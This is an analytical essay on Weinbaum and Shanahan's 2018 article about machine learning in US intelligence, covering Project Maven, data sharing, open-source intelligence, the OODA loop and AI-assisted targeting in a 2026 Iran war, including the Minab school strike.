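# "Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age" by Cortney Weinbaum and John Shanahan

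## The essay, its authors and its argument

*Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, by Cortney Weinbaum and John N.T. Shanahan, is an essay about what abundant data and machine learning mean for American intelligence agencies. It appeared in July 2018 on pages 4 to 9 of *Joint Force Quarterly* 90, a military journal from National Defense University Press. Weinbaum was a researcher at the RAND Corporation. Shanahan was the Air Force general in charge of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply machine learning to intelligence, starting with drone video. Weinbaum and Shanahan argue that sensors now collect far more than people can examine and that software can take over much of the sifting. They think the agencies will gain little from this unless they change what they collect, how they analyse it, and how they hire, train and buy.

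The essay concerns the Intelligence Community, which comprises the US government's civilian and military intelligence agencies. Most of its examples come from the Defense Intelligence Enterprise, the part that belongs to the armed services and the Department of Defense (which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025). The enterprise includes large agencies with national tasks, such as the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with imagery and maps. It also includes the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, but not the Central Intelligence Agency. Much of what the enterprise produces goes to commanders in the field, who may need it within minutes, which helps to explain why Weinbaum and Shanahan care so much about time.

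### The authors and Project Maven

Weinbaum began her career as an intelligence officer developing systems that collect radio-frequency and electromagnetic signatures, according to the Intelligence and National Security Alliance's profile *Cortney Weinbaum*. At RAND, a non-profit research institution, she has studied emerging technologies, unclassified intelligence and new ways for intelligence agencies to organise their workforce, all of which appear in the essay.

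Shanahan flew in F-4 and F-15E fighters as a weapons system officer and later commanded the Air Force's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance agency. The U.S. Air Force's biography *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan* lists him as Director for Defense Intelligence (Warfighter Support) from August 2015 to December 2018. The director ensures that the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world, have the intelligence policy and resources they need. He also ran Project Maven from April 2017. In December 2018 he became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an office for spreading AI across the armed forces. He retired in 2020, and the Pentagon folded the centre into a larger office in 2022. GovAI's *JAIC* (2018) dates the centre's founding memorandum to June 27, 2018, so the Pentagon was already reorganising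 for AI in the week before the essay came out.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven on April 26, 2017 with a memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Drone video is useful only after someone has watched it, recorded what it shows and reported it. Work ordered the new team to automate part of this process for the campaign against the Islamic State. People would first label objects in existing footage. Engineers would then supply computer-vision algorithms to detect and classify such objects and alert an analyst. They would add these algorithms to existing military systems in 90-day sprints. If this went well, the team would extend the method to other areas of defence intelligence. Work made the holder of Shanahan's post the team's director. That June, the project's $70 million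 in funding still depended on a transfer from Congress, according to *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017).

In 2017, Shanahan repeatedly explained why the Pentagon could not keep up with its data just by hiring more analysts. At a geospatial intelligence industry conference, he called adding 1,000 analysts "neither realistic nor feasible in today's fiscal environment", as quoted in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). That November, he told an audience in Washington that analysts were staring at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time, doing the same work as photographic interpreters in the Second World War. AIwire's *Algorithms at War* reported his remarks, including "We can't possibly exploit the data."

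That last remark is partly about budgets, and it leaves open whether a richer agency could have kept up by hiring more staff. Shanahan plainly doubted it, since he also said that brute force alone could not solve the problem. The first goals for the software were modest. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team from day to day, spoke of 38 classes of objects and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. A gain of that size matters, but it would disappear if the volume of video also tripled. Cukor added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Within nine years the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, was suggesting and ranking targets in the 2026 Iran war.

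Google, an early contractor on the project, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested against the work in 2018. Weinbaum and Shanahan call for partnerships with industry but do not mention the dispute.

### The argument

Weinbaum and Shanahan do not number their premises, and some of the reasoning sits in asides. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Data have outgrown human analysts. The agencies collect more than their staff can examine, in formats and systems that do not fit together.
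2. Threats leave less time. Faster missiles, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns may take effect before anybody has recognised them.
3. Rivals are adopting AI, China above all.
4. Machine learning can combine data from many sources and save time.
5. Therefore the agencies must change their collection, their analysis and their workforce.

Weinbaum and Shanahan make two separate complaints about data. The first is that there is too much video for anyone to watch, which a program that flags vehicles can help with. The second, more interesting complaint is that records sit in disconnected systems without common standards. Better algorithms alone would not fix this, because they cannot use data they cannot reach. Weinbaum and Shanahan describe the result as an ironic dilemma, in which analysts have too much data to search by hand and too little accessible data to confirm what they find.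 Their evidence for the access problem is what they saw "in our experiences". Both had worked inside the system, but they cite no audit or survey. For the volume problem, they cite the department's own roadmap for unmanned vehicles, which they read as planning for thousands of new air, sea and ground systems without a clear path for analysing what those systems record.

The essay opens with its premise about time, contrasting ballistic missiles that take tens of minutes to cross an ocean with hypersonic weapons that may take mere minutes. This contrast is misleading as stated, because long-range ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speed, and a glide weapon launched from the same place would not arrive in a small fraction of the time. However, the glide weapon flies lower, so ground radar detects it later and the defender can have less warning even when the flight is no shorter.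 The cyber example is stronger, because an attack may already have taken effect by the time an operator notices the "launch".

Weinbaum and Shanahan illustrate the power of machine learning with the example of companies that combine scattered data to predict which car or toothbrush somebody will buy. They say similar methods should serve intelligence. Project Maven is the only military programme they describe in any detail. They give its goal and first task but no results, although the team had planned to deliver its first algorithms by the end of 2017.

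Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in a November 2017 talk that the algorithms of the day needed enormous numbers of examples to learn from (transcript, Center for a New American Security, 2017). They therefore did well on traffic, which happens every day, and much less well on terrorism, which is rare. Trucks in drone footage are also common, but the surprise attacks that warning intelligence exists to catch are rare. The fourth premise is therefore much safer for sorting and matching than for prediction.

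Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the agencies need machine help. To reach the conclusion that they must reorganise, one more claim is necessary: that the agencies themselves are the bottleneck. Weinbaum and Shanahan do make it, in a single sentence, where they write that technology is evolving faster than the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community can implement it, train on it and use it. Most of their practical advice depends on that sentence. The advice comes as five recommendations:

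1. Begin every intelligence question from the assumption that the analyst needs all potentially relevant data, from every source.
2. Stop treating data as an IT problem, and build open systems around the operational problems they have to solve.
3. Make publicly available information (open-source intelligence) the first layer of knowledge, and use secret collection to fill the gaps.
4. Move analysts from processing single streams of data towards all-source analysis, which combines every kind of intelligence.
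5. Overhaul hiring, budgeting, procurement, and research and development.

The authors are fairly restrained about what they expect in return. They call information dominance "chimerical" and hope instead for temporal advantage, which means understanding and deciding sooner than an opponent, without knowing everything. They take this idea from John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). They also concede that over-reliance on technology is their proposal's "Achilles' heel" and that operators may be unable to explain what a "black box" system has produced.

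### China and the 2025 forecast

The premise about rivals is the easiest to check because it includes dated predictions. Weinbaum and Shanahan note that China had a national AI strategy backed by pledges of billions of dollars, that Chinese researchers published more journal articles on AI than Americans did, and that Chinese military strategists were preparing for combat too fast for human decisions. The United States had no comparable national strategy. They finish by quoting Schmidt, who also chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board. He predicted that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries" by 2030.

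The essay reads as though Schmidt himself predicted that China would surpass the United States in AI around 2025. Its source, Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), gives the same impression in its headline, though the article ties the timeline to China's national plan. The transcript shows that Schmidt was summarising the Chinese strategy and immediately attributed the claim to the Chinese government. His summary was loose, since the plan aimed for major breakthroughs by 2025 and global leadership by 2030, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. The essay also leaves out the more cautious estimate Schmidt gave when an audience member asked for his own. He said he assumed the American lead would last another five years, after which the two countries might be roughly level, and he found it hard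 to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

The timetable has not come true. On December 3, 2026, the highest-scoring public model was an American one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run, was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports these scores and measures the gap in days by counting back to the date when a public proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi was 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open-weight models by about three months.

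Raschka compared open models with closed ones, which only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. A Chinese company may have a stronger closed-weight model, which would make China's lag on this index shorter than 93 days. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, which could widen or narrow the gap. Other measures show open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. On cyber skills, which are closer to intelligence work, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails by six to seven months, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

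In October 2026, Schmidt said China was about six months behind the United States in AI, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He said the gap had been one to two years a year or two earlier. By that later estimate, China was still well behind at about the time when, under the quoted timetable, it should have been ahead.

The argument can still hold despite this, since it requires only that rivals are adopting AI quickly, and a gap of a few months suggests that China is at least able to. That gap is short compared with the two years or more that, according to the essay, it could take to hire and clear a new intelligence employee. A country that gets a model half a year late but puts it to use a year sooner is ahead in practice. Schmidt now credits China with advantages in cost and speed of deployment, and Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to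 U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The model rankings refute the dates but are weak evidence about military adoption, and none of these comparisons measures what the premise is about, which is what the Chinese armed forces have actually fielded.

### Evidence and reception

The essay proposes reforms to a system that both authors know from long experience. It reports no experiments or original data. Its 18 notes mostly cite newspapers, magazines, policy commentary and government documents, among them the National Defense Strategy and the report of the 9/11 Commission. None cites a research paper, and one cites an earlier opinion piece that Weinbaum wrote with colleagues. The essay quotes Schmidt only once, but the board he chaired is also the source for its claim that whoever collects and organises the most data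 will keep technological superiority. Shanahan was directing the kind of work he recommended, as the text openly states. All this is normal for a professional military journal, but it makes the essay better evidence of what informed insiders believed in 2018 than of whether machine learning improves intelligence.

In *Intelligence in a Data-driven Age by Cortney Weinbaum and John N.T. Shanahan*, published in India's *CLAWS Journal*, Prabhu (2019) called the essay a "must read" for his country's intelligence community. Prabhu, a colonel who taught at the Indian Army's School of Artillery, applied its argument to Pakistan and to China, whose closed society yields little intelligence by older methods. He accepted the forecast about China without question. As his own example of what data analysis can do, he cited a program that used public news records to place Osama bin Laden within 200 kilometres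 of where American forces later found him, which left about 125,000 square kilometres to search.

Taiwan's defence ministry published a full Chinese translation of the essay, *資料驅動時代下的情報作為*, in December 2018. The translation is mostly faithful, but one error affects the evidence. Weinbaum and Shanahan describe the disorder of intelligence data "in our experiences", which becomes "according to the experience of the United States" in the Chinese text. This attributes the two practitioners' own experience to the whole country.

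## What to collect and who may see it

Weinbaum and Shanahan complain that the agencies have disconnected systems, incompatible formats and no agreed ontology, meaning a shared set of categories for describing things and how they relate. Suppose one agency files a vehicle as a "military truck", another as a "transporter", and a third notes only its number plate. All three records may be correct, but a program cannot link them to the same vehicle until somebody works out how the entries correspond. Weinbaum and Shanahan blame these problems for wasted collection, late reports and missed warnings. They want agencies to combine data early and close to the sensor, which is much easier if the formats match from the start.

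Weinbaum and Shanahan also distinguish two ways of getting intelligence out of data. The usual way is to search for a single hidden fact, so agencies store more and more data in the hope that it contains every such fact. The other is to look for patterns across the data, such as weekly changes in traffic around a military base. The individual records don't have to be secret or even interesting, but analysts need a great many of them and must be able to match them by time and place. An agency that collects in bulk and stores the results in separate systems does badly at both, which leads to the essay's "ironic dilemma."

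### Why more data can make the search harder

A filter with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts when few records are relevant. In an invented example, a filter scans 1,000,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. It catches 95% of the relevant records and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. An analyst who spends a minute on each alert needs about four working weeks to check them all.

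Now suppose the agency adds nine million irrelevant records, giving it ten times as much data. The filter still produces 95 true alerts, but false alerts rise to 99,999 and the checking takes about 42 weeks, so the agency finds the same 95 records later. Real collection would usually bring in something useful. If the new records contained relevant material at the same rate as the old ones, the agency would find ten times as much, but it would also need ten times the labour. Weinbaum and Shanahan give no numbers, but they make the same point when they write that more collection "does not necessarily equate to more or better intelligence".

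To get back to the original ratio with a better filter, the agency would have to cut the rate of false alarms from 1% to 0.1%. It could also check each alert against a second source. The table assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and that its mistakes are independent.

| Records | Checks | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | one | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
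| 10 million | one | 95 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | two | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 10 million | two | about 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |

The second check loses about five relevant records and removes 99% of the false alerts. The complaint about disconnected systems is therefore important, because access to one more source may help analysts more than millions of extra records of the kind they already have.

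Pattern analysis would make some of the nine million "irrelevant" records useful. When an analyst judges a place or a week instead of a single record, ordinary records help establish what is normal. However, most unusual weeks are innocent too, so false alarms remain. There are also many more possible patterns than records. A million records form about 500 billion pairs, and ten million form about 50 trillion, so software that searches every pair for coincidences will find many.

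### All relevant data for every analyst

Weinbaum and Shanahan's first recommendation is that every analyst should start from all potentially relevant data. In support, they cite the 9/11 Commission, which in 2004 called for a network to share information across the government's internal boundaries. The commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, later said that he and most of his colleagues thought better communication between the agencies would have stopped the attack, as quoted in the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026).

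The best argument for the recommendation is that nobody can know in advance which record will matter, or which analyst will see why. The "need to know" rule, under which even cleared staff see only the secrets their task requires, depends on somebody making that judgement beforehand. Kean's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because investigators knew after the attack which records to look for, while analysts before it would have had to pick them out from many others that led nowhere. Sharing would have given more people the chance to connect the records, but it would not have removed the false leads.

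Weinbaum and Shanahan admit that their vision "threatens concepts of 'need to know'" and that security offices would have to weigh threats from outside against threats from within. Insiders can do serious damage. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from classified systems and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning could reach many of those cables because the government had widened access to them. A single secret can also be misused. In 2026 prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information about the timing of the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to win more than $400,000 on a prediction market, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Need-to-know rules cannot stop someone who has a legitimate reason to know a secret,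 but they do limit how many people are in that position and how much each of them can take.

A weaker version of the recommendation would avoid some of this risk. Weinbaum and Shanahan want data to sit in "discoverable archives". These could show analysts that a record exists, and whom to ask for it, without letting them open it. Analysts would not have access to everything, but they could find out when another office holds information they need.

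For data on US persons, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents, the law restricts what agencies may hold as well as who may see it. Weinbaum and Shanahan want to keep data because it may become relevant long after collection, but they concede that the procedures will depend heavily on whether a dataset includes Americans. Often nobody knows whether it does. Emily Harding writes in *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, that large datasets are rarely labeled this way and that Americans' records are often hard or impossible to find and remove. Software could do the sorting, but a filter as good as the one in the example would miss 5% of those records, or 50,000 in a dataset with a million records on Americans.

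Some in Congress want tighter limits. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would narrow the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. It would also bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons. Under such rules, an analyst could not have all potentially relevant data, no matter how well the systems worked.

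Weinbaum and Shanahan also raise the possibility that algorithms will read data fields that the analysts using them are not cleared to see. This could partly reconcile sharing with secrecy. For example, a program might read an informant's reports and advise an uncleared analyst to watch a certain warehouse. The analyst would not see the reports, but would learn that somebody knows about the warehouse, and with enough questions might work out who. The analyst also could not check the evidence. Weinbaum and Shanahan say that agencies may have to decide how far to trust such machines and how to audit them for both accidental flaws and flaws that an adversary has planted.

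The question was still open in 2026. The Senate bill would direct the Intelligence Community's chief AI officer to review whether access controls are adequate for the information used by agentic AI, which carries out multistep tasks on its own. The bill would also abolish the office of the community's chief data officer. Federal News Network reported that it was unclear in July whether anyone was doing the chief AI officer's job.

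### Systems built around problems

Under the second recommendation, an agency would begin with an operational task, such as finding mobile missile launchers, and then decide which data and software the task requires. It would also move from proprietary systems to open architecture, in which one supplier's software can connect to another's. According to Harding, proprietary systems come about because each contract brings in the contractor's own data standards, and the resulting systems often work together badly or not at all.

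Weinbaum and Shanahan expect agencies to send algorithms to the data more often than they move data to the algorithms. Thousands of hours of drone video are slow to copy, but a program that detects vehicles is small, so the agency can run it where the video is stored and send back only the detections. The raw video also stays with its owner, who may then be less reluctant to share. But someone still has to give the program access, and it will misclassify the data if its categories differ from the ones used locally.

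On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered much of this in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He gave the armed services and other parts of the department 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, their system interfaces and the means of access, at every level of classification. The under secretary for intelligence and security had the same deadline to establish ways of using intelligence data. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which had absorbed Shanahan's old AI centre, may now order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a "valid purpose". Officials who refuse its requests must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. Managers who buy AI must require interfaces and documentation that let other companies connect their products without the main contractor's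 help.

The seven-day rule is probably the most important part. Under need to know, the burden is on the person who asks. Hegseth kept the requirement for a valid purpose but also put a burden, with a deadline, on the person who refuses. He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive laws that protect Americans' data, but the memorandum leaves unclear how far it may waive the department's own security and privacy rules.

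The department had already ordered the catalogues in May 2021, and almost five years later Hegseth had to set a deadline. The delay supports Weinbaum and Shanahan's complaint that the department is slow to put technology to use, and it is a reason not to treat the 2026 order as proof that the data are now being shared. In August the Senate Intelligence Committee was still complaining of silos between military and intelligence programmes in space, which it said impeded its own oversight. The order also applies only to the Department of Defense, so an analyst who needs CIA records gains little from it.

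### Public information first

Weinbaum and Shanahan's third recommendation is to start from public information, which they say "flips a 60-year paradigm". They rightly reject the assumption that the most highly classified intelligence is the most reliable, since a report is classified according to how much harm its disclosure might do, whether or not it is true. They also note that policymakers increasingly turn to public information when classified reports arrive too late or are too secret to use.

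Weinbaum returned to the subject in *The Intelligence Community's Deadly Bias Toward Classified Sources* (RAND, 2021), arguing that the agencies had ignored intelligence simply because it was public. Russia had run its election influence campaigns openly on social media, where officers who looked only at classified sources would miss them. Advisers were urging Congress to create a centre to translate Chinese documents, although the government already had an open-source centre, which had shut down its website. Before the attack on the Capitol, people had publicly announced their plans for January 6, 2021. Weinbaum put much of the blame on organisation, because few intelligence jobs included responsibility for open sources and the office that specialised in them had lost importance under several administrations.

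The Russian example is Weinbaum's best, because it concerns a foreign government and material that analysts could lawfully have read. The Capitol example is more awkward because the organisers were Americans, and US law keeps the country's foreign intelligence agencies out of most domestic politics. She wanted open-source work to help identify how people become radicalised at home. Five Republican senators on the intelligence committee now object to intelligence offices doing roughly this kind of domestic work when it has no foreign connection.

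Dudley and Clopper (2023), who want more open-source work, raise a different objection. In *The Prevailing Narratives About Open-Source Intelligence Are Misguided*, they argue that the agencies have misunderstood what public data are good for. Dudley worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency and Clopper at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The agencies, they say, treat open sources as one more collection discipline, alongside spies and intercepted signals. An analyst writes down what is missing, a specialist looks for it, and the analyst pieces the findings together by hand. There is too much public data for this to work. Dudley drew the lesson from SABLE SPEAR, an experiment that used AI on unclassified data to trace the illicit fentanyl trade.

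Dudley and Clopper propose that algorithms should work out what is happening from public data, while analysts teach and check the models and spend the time saved on what the events mean. This goes further than Weinbaum and Shanahan do, since most of the factual work would be done with public data. Dudley and Clopper assert that most of the relevant data for any intelligence problem is public. Their examples are the investigation of the Boston Marathon bombing and the work of Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, on war crimes in Ukraine. Both involved reconstructing past events that had left visible traces, so they don't show that public data would reveal a plan that a government is trying to hide.

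Gavin Wilde, a former National Security Council official, based his argument on that gap. In *The IC's Biggest Open-Source Intelligence Challenge*, published by Just Security in 2023, he warned of mission creep, in which agencies would drift into work that others can do and neglect the work that only they can do. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence had learned the Kremlin's secret plans in detail, which Wilde argued was possible only through human or technical infiltration. Linguists and data scientists are scarce, so those an agency assigns to public data are unavailable for secret material. He also thought that advocates of open-source work expected too much of AI, and that analysts who found a pattern in a large dataset still had to justify their conclusions.

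Wilde only partly disagrees with Weinbaum and Shanahan. He accepts that open sources should add to secret intelligence and give it context, but he opposes the agencies trying to duplicate open-source collection and analysis on a large scale. The events before the invasion suggest a sensible way to divide the work. Commercial satellite images showed anyone who looked that Russian forces were gathering, and secret sources helped to explain why. The third recommendation, to check what is public before using scarce secret collection on it, is therefore a good rule for the order of work. It doesn't work as a ranking of importance, because secret collection may supply the only part a president needs to know.

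### Where open-source policy stands

In March 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the Intelligence Community, and the CIA released *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*. It was the first such strategy for the whole community, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had published one for the Department of Defense in 2012. According to CSIS, the agencies planned to stop buying the same data twice, keep a shared catalogue of public and commercial data, and make their systems compatible. They also planned to develop common methods and get unclassified reports to officials without security clearances. Getting reports to those officials is difficult because the agencies had designed their networks, printers and even bags for delivering secrets to cleared people.

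The strategy's period ends in 2026, and the official web page is now an archived copy. Congress has been slow to add to it. The House included major open-source reforms in its intelligence bill in 2025, but the final version left them out. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) tried again with provisions to improve sharing, reduce duplication and evaluate AI tools. The bill would also require the director of national intelligence to tell Congress how much each agency spends on open-source work and how many people do it. Congress apparently lacks a clear picture of either, which makes it hard to judge how far the agencies have adopted Weinbaum and Shanahan's third recommendation. The Senate committee's account of its bill describes no comparable package, though it records long-standing concern about low funding for commercial satellite imagery.

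An agency's searches of public data can also be sensitive. Starks (2026) reported in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open sources in November 2026. A source told him that the hackers had not reached classified networks. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress pointed out that an intruder who can see what analysts search for learns what the United States cares about and what it is missing. He added that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the internet. Starks does not report that the hackers saw any searches, but putting public information first carries that risk because agencies would do more of their early thinking on networks that are easier to attack.

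### Altered data

Public sources are also the easiest for an adversary to contaminate, since anybody can publish. Weinbaum and Shanahan expect machine learning to create new opportunities for deception through manipulated data. They want analysts trained to recognise such attempts and to use AI against sophisticated influence operations, but they do not say what the training should contain.

In the numerical example, the second check removed 99% of the false alerts only because its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If an adversary plants the same false report on a news site and in a commercial database, software that merely counts agreeing sources will rate the report as more reliable. Analysts therefore have to learn to trace records to their origins and check whether sources that agree are really independent. This skill is more valuable in shared systems, which give more people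 a chance to notice a contradiction but can also spread a false record to every office at once.

The Senate bill would order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. Good labels would help analysts avoid mistaking a machine's summary for a second source, but they would not expose data forged before an agency collected it. Data can also mislead without an adversary's involvement. The data used in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, were out of date. Weinbaum and Shanahan call data quality assurance an essential function, but the training they describe is about deliberate tampering. An analyst trained only to look for forgeries could still trust a genuine record that is several years old.

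## Machine analysis, speed and human judgement

Weinbaum and Shanahan want machine learning mainly for the time it could save. They explain why time matters with the OODA loop, in which John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, divided decision-making in conflict into four steps:

1. Observe: collect information about what is happening.
2. Orient: work out what the information means, in the light of experience, training, culture and existing beliefs.
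3. Decide: choose what to do.
4. Act: do it, which changes the situation and gives both sides something new to observe.

A side that completes the loop faster can act again while its opponent is still making sense of the last move. If this keeps happening, the opponent responds to situations that no longer exist. Weinbaum and Shanahan hope for this temporal advantage, and they also suggest using data to distort the opponent's understanding of the situation directly.

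Speed matters more when information goes out of date quickly. Suppose a mobile missile launcher parks for 20 minutes and then drives away. An air force that takes 30 minutes from first image to strike will miss it, while one that takes 15 minutes will hit it. Saving those 15 minutes matters very little if the target is a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.

The argument for machine learning has three premises: the faster side gains, making sense of data is what slows the agencies down, and machines can speed it up. The second has good support from people who did the work. Joseph Votel, the general who ran US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. But speeding up one step can move the delay to the next. If software proposes targets faster than people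 can check them, the officers who decide become the bottleneck and will be under pressure to check less.

Weinbaum and Shanahan mostly want machines to shorten observing and orienting, so that people can decide sooner. In places they go further and imagine software that weighs options and starts a response within milliseconds, before anyone has read the alert, while keeping to limits that people approved beforehand. Such software needn't remove human judgement, since people can do the slow thinking in advance. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, people made the decisive choices for the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 years earlier, when they designed the weapon and the mission, so the pilots did not have to improvise.

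### Objections to the loop

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, rejects the view of war behind the loop. In *Imaginaries of Omniscience* (2023), she argues that the Pentagon treats the ambiguity of life on the ground as noise that better sensors and software can remove. In her view, the ambiguity is often real, because whether a man is a fighter, a fighter's relative or a passer-by may depend on relationships that no sensor records. On this account, a military that believes its picture is complete will keep making enemies by mistake.

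A strike in Syria in October 2019 shows the problem. While special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, software from Project Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software found the vehicle, as it was designed to do, but did not establish who was in it, so in Boyd's terms it sped up observing and contributed very little to orienting.

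Suchman's criticism applies only partly to Weinbaum and Shanahan, who do not expect information dominance. It applies more strongly to their expectation that machines will make sense of data in real time, because this assumes the data contain the answer.

James Johnson, a scholar of AI and strategy, accepts Boyd's model but thinks automation enthusiasts misread it. In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022), he argues that orientation is the most important step in the loop and relies on human perception, emotion and rules of thumb. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but commanders face opponents who try to do something new. He concludes that AI can't reliably replace human understanding in command, and that wider use of AI will make that understanding more important. He also doubts that confining AI to small tactical tasks would contain its effects,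 because many fast tactical decisions can add up to a strategic change that nobody chose.

Johnson's claim about what AI cannot do is weaker than his point about small decisions adding up. He made the claim before the military began using large language models, which handle unfamiliar problems far better than the pattern-matching systems he had in mind. His point about small decisions doesn't depend on the limits of any particular technology, and the Iran war gives some reason to take it seriously.

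### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that American commanders used the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. About three months into the war, Shanahan explained how the system works at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. It combines about 170 sources of information. At its core it still detects, classifies and tracks objects, as the early Project Maven software did, and it now includes Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Shanahan thought it was fair to ask how much of the rest is AI and how much is ordinary record matching.

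Once a possible target is found, staff nominate it for attack, and a human commander, usually a three-star officer, approves or rejects it. For a deliberate target, such as a known base, staff can do most of this work long before a war. For a dynamic target, such as a launcher that has just appeared, the whole process may take only a few minutes.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, gives these figures in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. According to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, it also cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

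The aircrew warnings are the best evidence for temporal advantage. The new system is at least 400 times faster, and a warning about a missile battery is useless once the aircraft has flown into range. A false warning may force a crew to take a detour, which is less serious than the deaths a false target may cause. The figures for strikes are harder to interpret, because they don't show how many of the targets were worth hitting or how many of the strikes would have been impossible with older methods.

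Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that 1,000 strikes in a day left about 70 seconds to decide on each, if they were reviewed one after another. The exact figure is 86 seconds, which is the average gap between strikes rather than the time spent deciding on each. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have about 14 minutes per target, and staff may have vetted many of the targets years before. The time actually spent on each target is not public, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

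### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards base and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

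People had several chances to catch the mistake. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. The official also said an analyst had identified the building as a school years earlier, but that this was not widely known across the agencies. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

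Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on former military leaders, who thought the base had probably come from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Shanahan agreed at the Council on Foreign Relations panel that AI was probably not the root cause, though he said he had few facts and was relying on 36 years of military experience. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review also told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*,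 although its headline mentions only AI.

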